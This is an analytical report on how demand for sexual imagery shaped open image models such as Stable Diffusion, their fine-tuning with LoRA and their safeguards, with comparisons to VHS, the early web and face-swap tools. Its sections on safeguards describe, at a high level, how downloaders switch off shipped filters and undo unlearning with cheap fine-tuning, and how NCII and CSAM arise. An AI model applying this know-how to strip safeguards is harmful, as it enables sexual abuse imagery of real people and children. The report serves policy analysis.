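# How demand for sexual imagery has shaped open image models and their safeguards

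## Open image models and where their safeguards sit

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description. Some, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, run only on the developer's computers, and users reach them through a website. Others are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. Stability AI and its partners released the best known of these, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, and users have since adapted it and its successors on a large scale to make sexual pictures. Some of these pictures are lawful adult content, but others show real people without their consent or depict the sexual abuse of children.

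People often credit sexual material with spreading new media, from home video to the internet, and might explain the history of open image models the same way. To test that explanation, readers need to know what a model is, how users change one, and which of the developer's protections remain after a download.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney all work by diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, like the static on an untuned television, and has a neural network estimate the added noise. It then adjusts the network slightly to make its estimates more accurate. Training aims to minimize the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², in the notation of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), where ε is the added noise, x_t the noisy picture, t the stage of the noising, and ε_θ the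 network's estimate. To make a new picture after training, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the network estimates, typically for somewhere between 25 and 1,000 rounds.

An encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and layers inside the network use those numbers in each round's estimate, so the same static can become a cow under one prompt and a cathedral under another. The model learns to link words to shapes from the captions on its training pictures. It therefore draws most readily what those pictures showed, which is why so many later arguments are about what went into the training set.

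Early diffusion models worked on every pixel, and training a strong one could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Rombach and colleagues, whose method underlies Stable Diffusion, reduced the computation by compressing the picture first. If the compression shrinks each side eightfold, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, and the repeated denoising works on 4,096 positions instead of 262,144. After the last denoising step, a decoder expands the result to full size. Such reductions in computation made it possible to generate images on home computers.

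Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the network turns static and a prompt into an estimate of noise. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can generate images. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list five things that change when a developer publishes the weights. More people get access, they can customise the model far more freely than a company's website would allow, and they can run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer can neither recall the copies nor see how people use them. Kapoor and colleagues trace the benefits of open models to these same properties. For example, a hospital can keep its records on site, and no single company decides what everyone's models may produce. Privacy also matters to people who make sexual images. In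 *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, a study by Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) based on 28 interviews, one such creator said privacy was the "number one concern" for many friends.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a finished model, called the base model, further on a chosen set of pictures so that it can do something new or do an existing task better. If this training changes all the weights, it produces a complete new model, or checkpoint, as large as the original. Such a model is expensive to make and awkward to share.

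Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both problems. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft for language models, and developers later carried it over to images. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each original grid W untouched and learns a correction to it:

W' = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, and their product is the same size as W. The narrow dimension they share is the rank, r. If W has n_in columns and n_out rows, full fine-tuning adjusts n_in × n_out numbers, whereas the add-on has r × (n_in + n_out), a count given in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). For example, a 1280 by 1280 matrix has 1,638,400 parameters. At rank 8, B and A have 10,240 each, or 20,480 together, which is one eightieth as many.

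The correction can still change every number in the original grid, but only in patterns made by combining a few simple ones. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task seldom needs more than this, and their experiments on language models supported the idea. Training takes less memory because the program doesn't need to keep working records for the frozen weights. The saved files shrink even more. In their example using OpenAI's GPT-3, the part stored for each new task fell from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 35 terabytes as separate models, but 354 gigabytes as one base model with a hundred add-ons.

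A file that small is easy to publish, and users can add it to a base model, remove it or combine it with others. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that 94% of some 232,000 items published on Civitai, the largest platform for sharing such files, were add-ons of this general type and only about 4% were checkpoints. But an add-on works only with a compatible base model. Each new add-on makes its base model a little more useful to the next person, so a model that becomes popular early has an advantage that may be unrelated to the content of its images.

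### Five places for a safeguard

A developer or distributor can try to prevent unwanted pictures at five points: the training data, the weights, a filter program shipped with the model, a hosted service, and licences or platform rules. These safeguards differ greatly in how well they work once a copy of the model is on someone else's computer.

The weakest safeguard is the safety filter shipped with a model, a separate program that checks the prompt or the finished picture and blocks some of them. Stable Diffusion came with one. The filter runs on the user's machine, and the model works without it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such filters worth releasing but trivial for a downloader to switch off. A filter may still spare people pictures they did not ask for, even if it does little to stop those who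 want them.

Filters work much better on a hosted service, where the operator runs the model and sees every request. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI checked both prompts and finished images, blocked celebrities' names, required registration, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system after release. Researchers still got it to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. These protections hold because users never have access to the weights, but they are only as strict as the operator chooses, as the misuse of xAI's Grok in late 2025 showed.

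Changes to the weights travel with a download. One such change is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove an ability the model already has. But users can try to reverse it with more training. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in outside tests, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The inventors of such methods often report thousands. Most of this evidence comes from language models, and work on image models may be catching up. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method that resisted retraining on sexual pictures for up to 2,500 steps. But even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues.

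Data filtering removes certain pictures before training begins, so the model never develops the ability to generate similar ones, and there is no suppressed ability to recover later. In language models, filtering has worked well against whole fields of technical knowledge but poorly against simpler tendencies such as toxic speech. Nudity is difficult to keep out of an image model because a filtered model can still learn it through fine-tuning, and suitable pictures are easy to find. But someone has to do that fine-tuning before anyone can misuse the model this way, which takes effort and may reduce image quality.

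A model's licence remains legally in force after download, but a developer who cannot see what users do with the model has little means of enforcing it. A model-hosting platform, a site where people publish and download models, can enforce its own rules by refusing or deleting files. This makes the files harder to find but does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

A safeguard can still be useful even if some people get around it. Kamachee and colleagues compare the case with online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though a determined searcher could still find the pirated copy. Many people who make sexual images of others without consent are teenagers with little technical skill, and small obstacles may well stop some of them. The analogy is only suggestive, because someone who can't find a pirated film may be able to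 buy it legally at a fair price, and abusive images have no such legal substitute. Kapoor and colleagues propose a stricter test called marginal risk, which is how much harm open models add beyond what closed models and older tools such as Photoshop already allow. When they surveyed seven kinds of misuse in 2024, including sexual images of real people, they found that past studies had mostly failed to measure this added harm.

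### Three kinds of content

Lawful adult content shows consenting adults or fictional ones. In the United States, free-speech law protects it unless a court finds it obscene, and the definition of obscenity is notoriously vague.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such pictures on X, classifies AI-made NCII as image-based sexual abuse, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that its targets are overwhelmingly women and girls. Whether an image is NCII depends on the person's identity and consent, which the image alone can't establish. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act is narrower and covers images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from authentic ones. A sexual cartoon of a classmate, made without their consent, might fall outside the Act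 but still be abuse in the wider sense.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is photographed or generated imagery that depicts the sexual abuse of someone under 18. Consent is irrelevant because a child cannot give it. Jurists still disagree about wholly fictional drawings, and Mink and colleagues note that human raters often disagree about whether a generated figure is a child.

The abilities a model needs for all three overlap heavily, so one safeguard may affect them all, but statistics about one can't be assumed to hold for the others. The most common statistic is the share of pictures or models that a platform labels NSFW, "not safe for work". If everything above the mildest of Civitai's five levels is counted as NSFW, the label covers everything from revealing clothes or violence to explicit sex. The automatic classifiers behind such labels are also more likely to flag images of women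 as explicit than images of men. A rising share might reflect more pornography, more swimwear or a change in the classifier, and it doesn't show whether the people pictured are real.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined 15,349 adapted versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model family from Black Forest Labs. The titles and descriptions of 2,081 indicated that they were meant to reproduce an identifiable person. Only 619 had titles advertising sexual content, and 257 fell into both groups. Neither total is a reliable count of NCII models, because a model of an actress can make ordinary portraits as well as sexual ones, and uploaders have reason to hide a purpose that breaks the rules. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the platforms' data cannot be used to measure how much NCII people generate.

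Researchers sometimes estimate NCII indirectly. Kamachee and colleagues, for example, assume that a model's use for sexual content in general tracks its use for NCII, because looking for NCII directly is legally and ethically hazardous. They concede that cartoon pornography weakens the link. CSAM is even harder to study directly. The usable counts come from hotlines and from companies' reports, and the methods of finding material differ between sources.

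### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that demand for sexual imagery influences which open models people adopt, how they adapt them, and which safeguards they remove. Showing that many people make sexual images is not enough to establish this, since any widely used image tool will often be used for sexual images.

Interviews partly support the claim. Mink and colleagues spoke to 28 makers in 2025. Most produced images, and 16 had built their own set-ups for doing so, often from open models and LoRAs. Many wanted sexual material that suited them better than what they could find. Others wanted to make art, earn money, solve a technical problem or defy what they saw as corporate censorship, and some had several of these motives. One man joined sexual communities because the people there knew most about training models. Another took up the hobby after a chatbot's filters annoyed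 him while he was writing stories and poems. The sample came largely from one online community devoted to sexual content, so the interviews can show that makers have mixed motives, but not how common each motive is.

Image quality is the most obvious rival explanation. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux appeared, and Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to better pictures and cheaper customisation. Low hardware requirements could have the same effect, as could a permissive licence, which lets people build businesses and services on a model. People may also want control over the programs on their own computers, and so resent any filter, whatever it blocks.

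These explanations make different predictions. If people choose models for their quality or because they run on cheap hardware, a model's share of sexual use should roughly match its share of all other use. A large gap between the two shares suggests a cause specific to sex. If people choose models for their licences, models with similar terms should be about equally popular, even if only one can draw nudes. If users mainly want control, a model that cannot draw nudes should keep them as long as they may modify it freely, and they should remove filters about as eagerly for non-sexual purposes as for sexual ones.

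The best evidence would come from a developer that changed how it treats nudity and little else. Stable Diffusion's successive versions come closest, though Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in architecture or in the community's tastes may explain part of the pattern. Sudden bans also provide useful evidence because they show who leaves and what they take with them.

When users abandon a model, poor quality and demand for sexual imagery are hard to separate completely as reasons. A model trained without images of unclothed bodies may draw clothed ones badly, which would also give people with no interest in pornography a reason to leave. Distinguishing the two reasons requires looking at what the departing users had been making and whether they then chose the better model or merely the less restricted one.

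## Earlier technologies: video recorders, the web and face-swap tools

The belief that pornography decides which technologies win is older than image generators, and people who hold it usually cite the videocassette recorder. Sony launched its Betamax format in 1975, and JVC launched VHS a year later. Neither company's machines could play the other's tapes. By the end of the 1980s, Sony and its partners had stopped making Betamax machines. According to the popular account, Sony kept pornography off its format while JVC allowed it, so buyers chose VHS.

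### VHS and Betamax

Scholars have also repeated this account. *The Irresistible Rise of Porn* (Bakker and Taalas, 2007) cites six works for it but concedes that reliable documentation is "pretty hard to find". Sony had a policy against pornography, but Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech* reports, from Patchen Barss's book *The Erotic Engine*, that the policy applied only to material Sony produced itself and that Betamax owners had plenty of adult tapes. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, suspects that the legend began with Sony's refusal to copy adult films at its own duplication plants. Sony could not stop independent plants from copying such films onto Betamax cassettes, however.

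So people who wanted to watch pornography at home had a reason to buy a video recorder, but not much reason to prefer VHS. Demand can determine which of two rival products wins only if one of them meets it noticeably worse.

Business historians explain VHS's victory over Betamax more fully through the alliances that JVC and Sony made, which *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces month by month. Sony began preparing its factory before it approached other firms. It turned Hitachi away in July 1975 because it did not think Betamax was ready to license, and it disliked building machines for other companies to sell under their own names. JVC was willing to do that, and it let its partners help refine the design. By the end of 1976 it had the support of Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and its parent company, Matsushita. In 1978 the VHS firms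 could make 126,000 recorders a month, compared with 65,000 for the Betamax firms. Betamax, which had taken 58% of the market in 1975–77, fell behind that year and never recovered.

Recording time also favoured VHS. The first Betamax tapes ran for one hour and the first VHS tapes for two. The American company RCA had already concluded from a trial with 200 customers that people needed at least two hours. Sony caught up within five months. RCA then asked for a machine that could record a whole football game, and Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and doubled the time to four hours. Sony did not match that until March 1979. Hall treats recording time and licensing as the two main causes of VHS's success, though he overstates how far Sony kept Betamax to itself, since Toshiba and Sanyo also made Betamax machines.

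It is unclear whether VHS machines were cheaper than Betamax machines in shops. Hall argues that competition among VHS makers made their machines cheaper, whereas Cusumano and colleagues found that basic models of both formats cost about the same. The gap was clearer in wholesale prices. In 1977 the American television company Zenith was paying Sony $100 more per Betamax machine than RCA paid Matsushita for VHS machines, and Zenith demanded new terms.

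The best argument for pornography's influence is about timing. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* summarizes research by Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology at Texas A&M University. He found that adult tapes reached American shops in 1977, a year before regular Hollywood releases, and made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold over the next few years, when VHS took the lead. A small lead can grow by itself, because shops stock tapes for the more common machine and buyers then choose the machine with more tapes. Add-ons give a popular image model a similar advantage.

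But three-quarters of American owners in the late 1970s bought no recorded tapes and used their machines mainly to record television. By the time tapes began to affect which machine people bought, in the 1980s, VHS had been ahead for years and the adult share of tape sales was falling, to under 25% by the middle of the decade. Cusumano and colleagues conclude that VHS would probably have won in the long run even without its advantage in the rental shops. They don't weigh pornography separately, which is typical of the field. Alilunas (2010), in *The Death and Life of the Back Room*, complains that histories of home video give adult films a paragraph or nothing. This lack of coverage is poor evidence that the films didn't matter.

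There is much better evidence that pornography supported home video in its first years. Alilunas cites early estimates that adult tapes made up as much as half of all rentals before Hollywood began releasing films steadily, and notes that one pioneering Manhattan video shop started in the lobby of an adult cinema. Even Blockbuster, the rental chain that refused to stock such films, took its business model from a former adult-video distributor, according to Film Comment's *Readings*, which reviews a later book by Alilunas. Barss argues that pornography customers' willingness to pay high prices kept manufacturers and shops in business in 1979, when fewer than 1% of American households owned a recorder. All these figures are rough. Alilunas warns that details in the history of adult film often lack citations or supporting evidence, and that scholars often have to rely on the industry itself.

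The later contest between the disc formats HD DVD and Blu-ray proves little about pornography's influence, because observers disagree about which side the industry took. Blu-ray won, and people who doubt that influence cite the contest as a counterexample. Digital Trends reports that pornographers preferred HD DVD, but Bakker and Taalas, writing in 2007 while the contest was still going on, reported that big companies preferred Blu-ray for adult titles.

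### Payments and video on the early web

Pornographers are often said to have built web systems that everyone else later used, and the evidence for this is strongest for payments. *The Adult Online Entertainment Industry*, a 2002 National Academies chapter, describes billing companies that handled card payments for adult sites for a fee on each transaction. Many of these sites were small, and some had no merchant account of their own. Customers' card statements showed the billing company's name instead of the site's, which spared them some embarrassment. Other firms sold age verification and accepted a credit card number as proof of age. Sites also paid one another for each visitor or new subscriber they sent.

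This shows that the sex trade used online payments early and heavily and adapted them to its own needs, but not that other shops would have lacked them otherwise. American Heritage credits pornographers with "some of the systems" for verifying online transactions but does not name any. Digital Trends says that adult sites adopted safer payment methods years before Amazon or eBay existed, but it dates the change to the mid-1990s, and both companies opened in 1995. The trade's billing practices were also not always a good model for others. In 2001 a group of adult firms paid $30 million after the US Federal Trade Commission accused them of charging people for services advertised as free and billing some who had never visited the sites.

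Video is a similar case. Adult sites made up only about 1.5% of the public web, yet the two largest individual buyers of bandwidth in the United States were adult companies. Their spending must have helped the firms that carried the traffic. Some adult companies also invested in new technology. Virtual Dreams, for example, spent half of its monthly profit of $700,000 on improving its interactive video. But the National Academies chapter found that the vast majority of online adult content in 2002 was still photographs, and it predicted that live and recorded video would spread as more homes got fast connections. The growth of sexual video therefore depended on faster networks at least as much as it contributed to them. Many of the chapter's figures come from interviews with people in the business, who may have overstated their own importance.

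Coopersmith sees the same sequence in one technology after another. People who want sexual material pay for a new device while it is expensive and awkward to use, the market becomes established, and then a larger public arrives that mostly wants the device for other purposes. A technology can follow this pattern and still fail later. Sexual services accounted for between a third and a half of early traffic on Minitel, the French network of home terminals that preceded the web, but the web still replaced it.

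### Face-swap videos

In late 2017 a Reddit user with the name "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which a program had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The program learned from many pictures of both faces, then redrew one with the expressions of the other. Others joined in on a forum named after the user. Reddit banned the forum in 2018 for breaking its rules, but by then the method and the software had spread well beyond it.

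With face-swap tools, demand for sexual imagery supplied developers as well as early customers. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the growth of such tools after 2017 partly to open software that communities devoted to synthetic sexual content developed and released. DeepFaceLab, the best-known face-swap program, was free on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, so it remained available whatever Reddit did. People also used it for comedy clips and film effects.

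DeepFaceLab was difficult to use well. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, review earlier studies of Reddit and of MrDeepFakes, a site devoted to these videos, and report that a small number of skilled people made most of the material. These creators mainly targeted female celebrities, partly because of their fame and partly because the program needed many pictures of a face, so it worked best on people who had been filmed for years.

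MrDeepFakes opened in 2018, according to The Independent's *Massive deepfake AI porn site shutting down for good*. The date suggests, but doesn't prove, that the site took in people Reddit had expelled. It combined a video library with forums where users could discuss techniques and commission work, and some were willing to pay as much as $1,500. At its peak it held about 43,000 videos by nearly 4,000 creators, and visitors had watched them more than 1.5 billion times. Its rules allowed only celebrities as targets, but NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports several cases involving people who were not public figures.

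In June 2019, an anonymous developer released DeepNude, an app that let people make such images without any skill. From one photograph of a clothed woman, it produced a picture of her with an invented naked body. It did not work properly on men. The developer withdrew it within days, after the technology site Motherboard reported on it and visitors overwhelmed its servers. People who already had the app kept sharing it, and altered versions appeared. GitHub deleted some copies of the code, but others kept circulating. Today's nudification services sell much the same function through a website.

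DeepNude let people without expertise make sexual images of real people before Stable Diffusion arrived in 2022, which complicates the usual history in which only experts could do so. Kamachee and colleagues list several limits on the older tools, including poor realism, a narrow range of results and the skill they required. DeepNude removed the need for skill but could do only one thing, often badly. Newer models removed the other limits. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from September 2022, could teach a model to reproduce a particular person from three to five pictures.

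MrDeepFakes, the largest collection of deepfake porn videos, closed on May 4, 2025. A notice on its homepage said that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that the site had lost data. 404 Media, in *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, could not establish which provider had left or why. Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act less than a week earlier, and the German newspaper Der Spiegel had said in January that it had identified the person behind the site. Either may have influenced the provider, but no one has shown that it did. The provider's decision took the site offline after seven years of public criticism had failed to do so.

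Cui and colleagues collected posts from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan between January and March 2026 and found 24,105 sexual images and videos that they judged to be AI-made depictions of real people. People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. They attribute the change to easier tools and to a forum culture in which users ask others to make pictures of people they know.

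The two percentages are not directly comparable, because MrDeepFakes banned the targets that 4chan allows. Some of the difference would have appeared even if the technology had not changed. The program that sorted celebrities from others also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels on 88 of 100 test images. To measure the effect of easier tools, researchers would need counts from a single site over several years. The study also began eight months after MrDeepFakes closed, so it cannot show how many of that site's users moved to 4chan. Skill still mattered, however. A small group of active producers supplied much of the forum's material, and the most prolific posted 780 items.

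### Where the comparison fails

Like the first buyers of adult videotapes, the face-swap users who gathered on Reddit in 2017 put up with an awkward new technology, before most people had any use for it, because they wanted sexual material. Video customers had to wait for Matsushita's engineers to lengthen the tape, but face-swap users wrote programs and guides themselves and gave them away, so their interest in sex directly changed what the tools could do.

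Sony also had more control over supply than DeepNude's developer did. It could end Betamax by closing its production lines, after which the remaining machines slowly wore out. DeepNude's developer could not recall copies already in circulation, and neither can the developer of an open image model. Neither the Reddit ban nor DeepNude's withdrawal came with measurements of how much it reduced use.

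The most important difference is that a video recorder did not make the content, so someone had to film performers first. Bakker and Taalas point out that camcorders let amateurs make pornography cheaply, but even an amateur needed a person to film. A face-swap program needs only pictures of its target, who may never learn of the result.

As ordinary films filled the video shops, pornography's share of the market shrank and it became less important to the industry. The sexual share of what people make with image generators could shrink in the same way. But the number of people depicted without their consent could keep rising, because people would be making more images overall and each new user can choose a new target.

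## Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL: what happened when nudity was filtered out

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, which drew nudity badly because the company had removed adult images from the training data. The earlier versions, which drew nudity readily, stayed free to download, and Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023, could draw it too. Users who wanted sexual images therefore had a reason to choose one version over another, whereas people who wanted pornography had little reason to prefer VHS to Betamax, since both played adult tapes.

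### Version 1 and the dispute over 1.5

Several organizations contributed to Stable Diffusion. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser led the work from a research group at LMU Munich, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Esser worked for Runway, a New York company, and Rombach joined Stability AI, which donated computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a weakly filtered index of pictures on the web compiled by the nonprofit LAION. It contained a good deal of pornography and, as researchers later found, some CSAM.

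As precautions for the August 2022 release, Stability AI ran a beta test, wrote a licence and a user agreement, and included the removable safety filter. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the beta test covered sexual images of real people. The licence did not ban pornography as such. Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to the US Congress, describes the licence as prohibiting "unlawful, exploitative, or misleading use", and adds that the user ultimately determines what a model makes.

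The shared authorship led to a dispute in October 2022, when Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face and Stability AI asked the platform to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, made the request public in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both companies to respond there. Runway's chief executive replied that Runway had not breached anyone's rights and thanked Stability AI for the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

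Some commenters in the thread suspected that Stability AI had held back version 1.5 until it could restrict sexual images, though the company gave no reason there. One argued that restricting later versions would only lead fewer people to upgrade, because version 1.4 was already in circulation and people had quickly learned to switch off its filter. The next release seemed to confirm this prediction.

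### Version 2.0 and the protest

Stability AI announced version 2.0 on November 24, 2022. The developers had trained it from scratch, so it inherited none of version 1's ability to draw nudity. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card*, they used a part of LAION-5B that a classifier had screened for explicit pornography. The classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, and the developers set the cut-off at 0.1. A cut-off that low removes most pornography, but also many ordinary pictures that the classifier rates as only possibly unsafe.

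Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the filtering was meant to protect children. A model trained on images of children and sexual images can combine the two, even if no training image did. Mostaque wrote on the chat service Discord that you "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model," according to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). Users also suspected that the company feared lawsuits from artists, and Mostaque did not answer when The Verge asked about this.

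Many users were angry and said the company had "nerfed" the model. One called the removal censorship and contrary to the spirit of open source. According to Artnet News, another asked on Discord, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" Others saw little to worry about, since the earlier versions still worked and they expected someone to soon train the new one to generate nudes.

Mostaque more or less agreed with the second group. He compared the model to a pizza base to which people could add their own toppings. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he argued that adding material to a trained model is much easier than removing it, so a base model should start with less. He also said that no critic had given him a good reason to publish a model that could depict both children and pornography. Some of the critics were already planning an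 unrestricted model, Unstable Diffusion.

People also complained about version 2.0 because it was much worse at imitating particular artists and drawing celebrities. This had a separate cause, a change in the encoder that interprets prompts. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, while version 2 used a new encoder called OpenCLIP. Mostaque said that OpenAI's undisclosed training data had included many artists and celebrities and that LAION's did not. He denied having removed any artist's work. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, called version 2.0 "a very different model" in which many old prompting tricks no longer worked. Negative prompts, which tell the model what to leave out of a picture, worked extremely well.

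The filter had also worsened pictures that had nothing to do with sex. Two weeks after the release, Stability AI conceded in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

For version 2.1, the developers trained 2.0 further with a looser filter. According to Stability AI's model card, the last stage of this training used a cut-off of 0.98, which removes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI said that the filter still removed adult content and that the new version drew better anatomy and hands. Some nudity probably got through, though, because the cut-off was so high.

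OpenAI had also filtered sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, which it released in April 2022, and it too faced accusations of censorship. But DALL-E 2 ran only on OpenAI's computers, so users could not keep an older copy or add what was missing. Stability AI, by contrast, had to persuade people to give up a model they already had.

### The three generations compared

Kamachee and colleagues measured the result on Civitai, whose users post pictures as well as models. They searched the pictures from each generation of Stable Diffusion for three common words for nudity or sexual content, and counted the adapted models tagged NSFW. They also divided the number of NSFW models by the number of other models, and the last row of the table is based on that ratio.

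| | Version 1 | Version 2 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult images in the training data | Yes | Filtered out | Not disclosed |
| Search hits for three NSFW terms | More than 179,345 | 128 | More than 300,000 |
| Models tagged NSFW | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of NSFW to other models | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other models (calculated) | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |

The search hits are the least useful of these figures, though the most striking. Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search, and one of the three searches for version 1 exceeded that limit. The total for XL is exactly 300,000, so all three of its searches may have exceeded it too. The hits therefore cannot show whether version 1 or XL has more sexual pictures, although a higher limit could only widen the gap between either of them and version 2. The hits also don't measure use, because they miss pictures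 that people made at home and kept to themselves, and they may count a picture twice if it matches two of the search words. Most importantly, a low number of sexual pictures means little unless it is compared with the number of ordinary pictures people made with the same model.

The filter's effect looks much smaller when NSFW models are compared with other models. Version 2 had about 200 times fewer NSFW models than version 1, but it also had about 80 times fewer of all other models. People who wanted to adapt a model for landscapes, cartoon styles or product pictures avoided it too. The ratio of NSFW models to other models fell from 0.49 for version 1 to 0.20 for version 2, so the part of the gap specific to NSFW models is a factor of about two and a half.

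That factor could overstate or understate demand for sexual images. It could overstate demand because nearly all sexual models depict people, whom version 2.0 drew poorly, while many other models depict buildings and scenery, which it drew well. Sexual models would then have become scarcer relative to the rest even if nobody had cared about nudity. Comparing only models that draw people would be fairer. The factor could understate demand because many people who make sexual models also make ordinary ones. If they stayed with version 1 because it could draw nudity, their other work stayed there too, including the guides and tools they wrote for everyone else.

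Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who described the weaknesses of Stable Diffusion 2.0 differently. One wrote that the community had abandoned 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". Another, defending the model, named celebrities and artists as weaknesses alongside NSFW content. A few selected posts are not enough to show which weakness mattered most.

Version 1's head start is one of the rival explanations that can be ruled out, at least as a full explanation. Version 1 had been available for only three months when 2.0 came out, and people had built hundreds of models and other projects on it, according to Stability AI. XL came out eight months after 2.0, when version 1 had a much longer lead, and still attracted some 46,000 adapted models.

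The licence is also unlikely to explain the gap between versions 1 and 2. The listing for Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1-base* shows a licence similar to version 1's, and users could modify both generations freely. A desire for control doesn't explain the gap either, because anyone who objected on principle to the missing nudity was free to put it back.

It is harder to rule out poor pictures of people as the main reason users avoided version 2. Version 2.1 was supposed to fix this problem, so it should have brought many users back if that were the main reason. The counts for version 2 are tiny even with 2.1 included. But 2.1 kept the new encoder, and many people may have stopped paying attention by then.

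XL adds less to the case than it seems to. Kamachee and colleagues write that Stability AI "appears to have reverted" to training on sexual images, but the company's technical report on XL gives no details about this. They infer the change partly from how much sexual material people made with XL, so that material is not independent evidence that the training data caused it. XL does show that Stability AI could still attract users with a new model, and that people who wanted sexual images were willing to use it.

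Even so, the filter did what Mostaque had said it would do to version 2 itself. Anyone could have trained nudity back into it, and he had practically invited them to, but Civitai ended up with only 186 NSFW models based on it. People who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1, so few of them had any reason to repair version 2, and the low number doesn't show that repairing it was hard. If version 1 had never existed, more people would probably have tried. Because version 1 was still available, the filter probably also did little to reduce the total number of sexual images, at least those made by people who already had version 1.

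### Stable Diffusion 3 and the withdrawal of 1.5

After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, Civitai temporarily suspended every model based on it because of concerns about the licence, according to Landian News' *Civitai Halts All Stable Diffusion 3 Model Releases Amid Copyright Concerns*. Civitai worried that Stability AI was claiming rights over any model that users fine-tuned from version 3, and even over unrelated models trained on images version 3 had generated. Those terms were as much a reason to avoid version 3 for people publishing landscapes as for people publishing nudes. The fact that version 3 also attracted few adaptations is therefore poor evidence that users wanted nudity.

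Version 1.5 remained in heavy use. Stanford researchers had called it the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery" in a report on abuse images in LAION-5B, and some of them wanted platforms to stop distributing models that could still produce CSAM. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Days later, in August 2024, Runway removed its original copy from Hugging Face, describing this as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, but Runway did not say so.

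The removal had little visible effect on the model's availability. Other users had put a copy on Hugging Face by early September. In their later study of celebrity models, Hawkins and colleagues found that people were downloading version 1.5 from the platform more than 3 million times a month, compared with 1.1 million for the main version of the much newer Flux. At another time, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million recent downloads for the copy. One person or server may download a model many times, and most of these downloads may have had nothing to do with sex, since many programs rely on version 1.5.

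Runway could have made the withdrawal more effective by asking Hugging Face to delete the copies too, but the licence would have been an obstacle. As a commenter pointed out during the 2022 dispute, it gives every recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to reproduce and distribute the model, subject to conditions. A platform can still refuse to host the files if its own rules allow it to.

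### The 2025 ban on sexual content

Stability AI's rules are now much stricter than the 2022 licence. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since July 31, 2025, prohibits using the company's technology for any content "relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence", which covers lawful pornography as well as NCII and CSAM. It also prohibits bypassing the safeguards in the company's products, and the company promises to report CSAM to the authorities.

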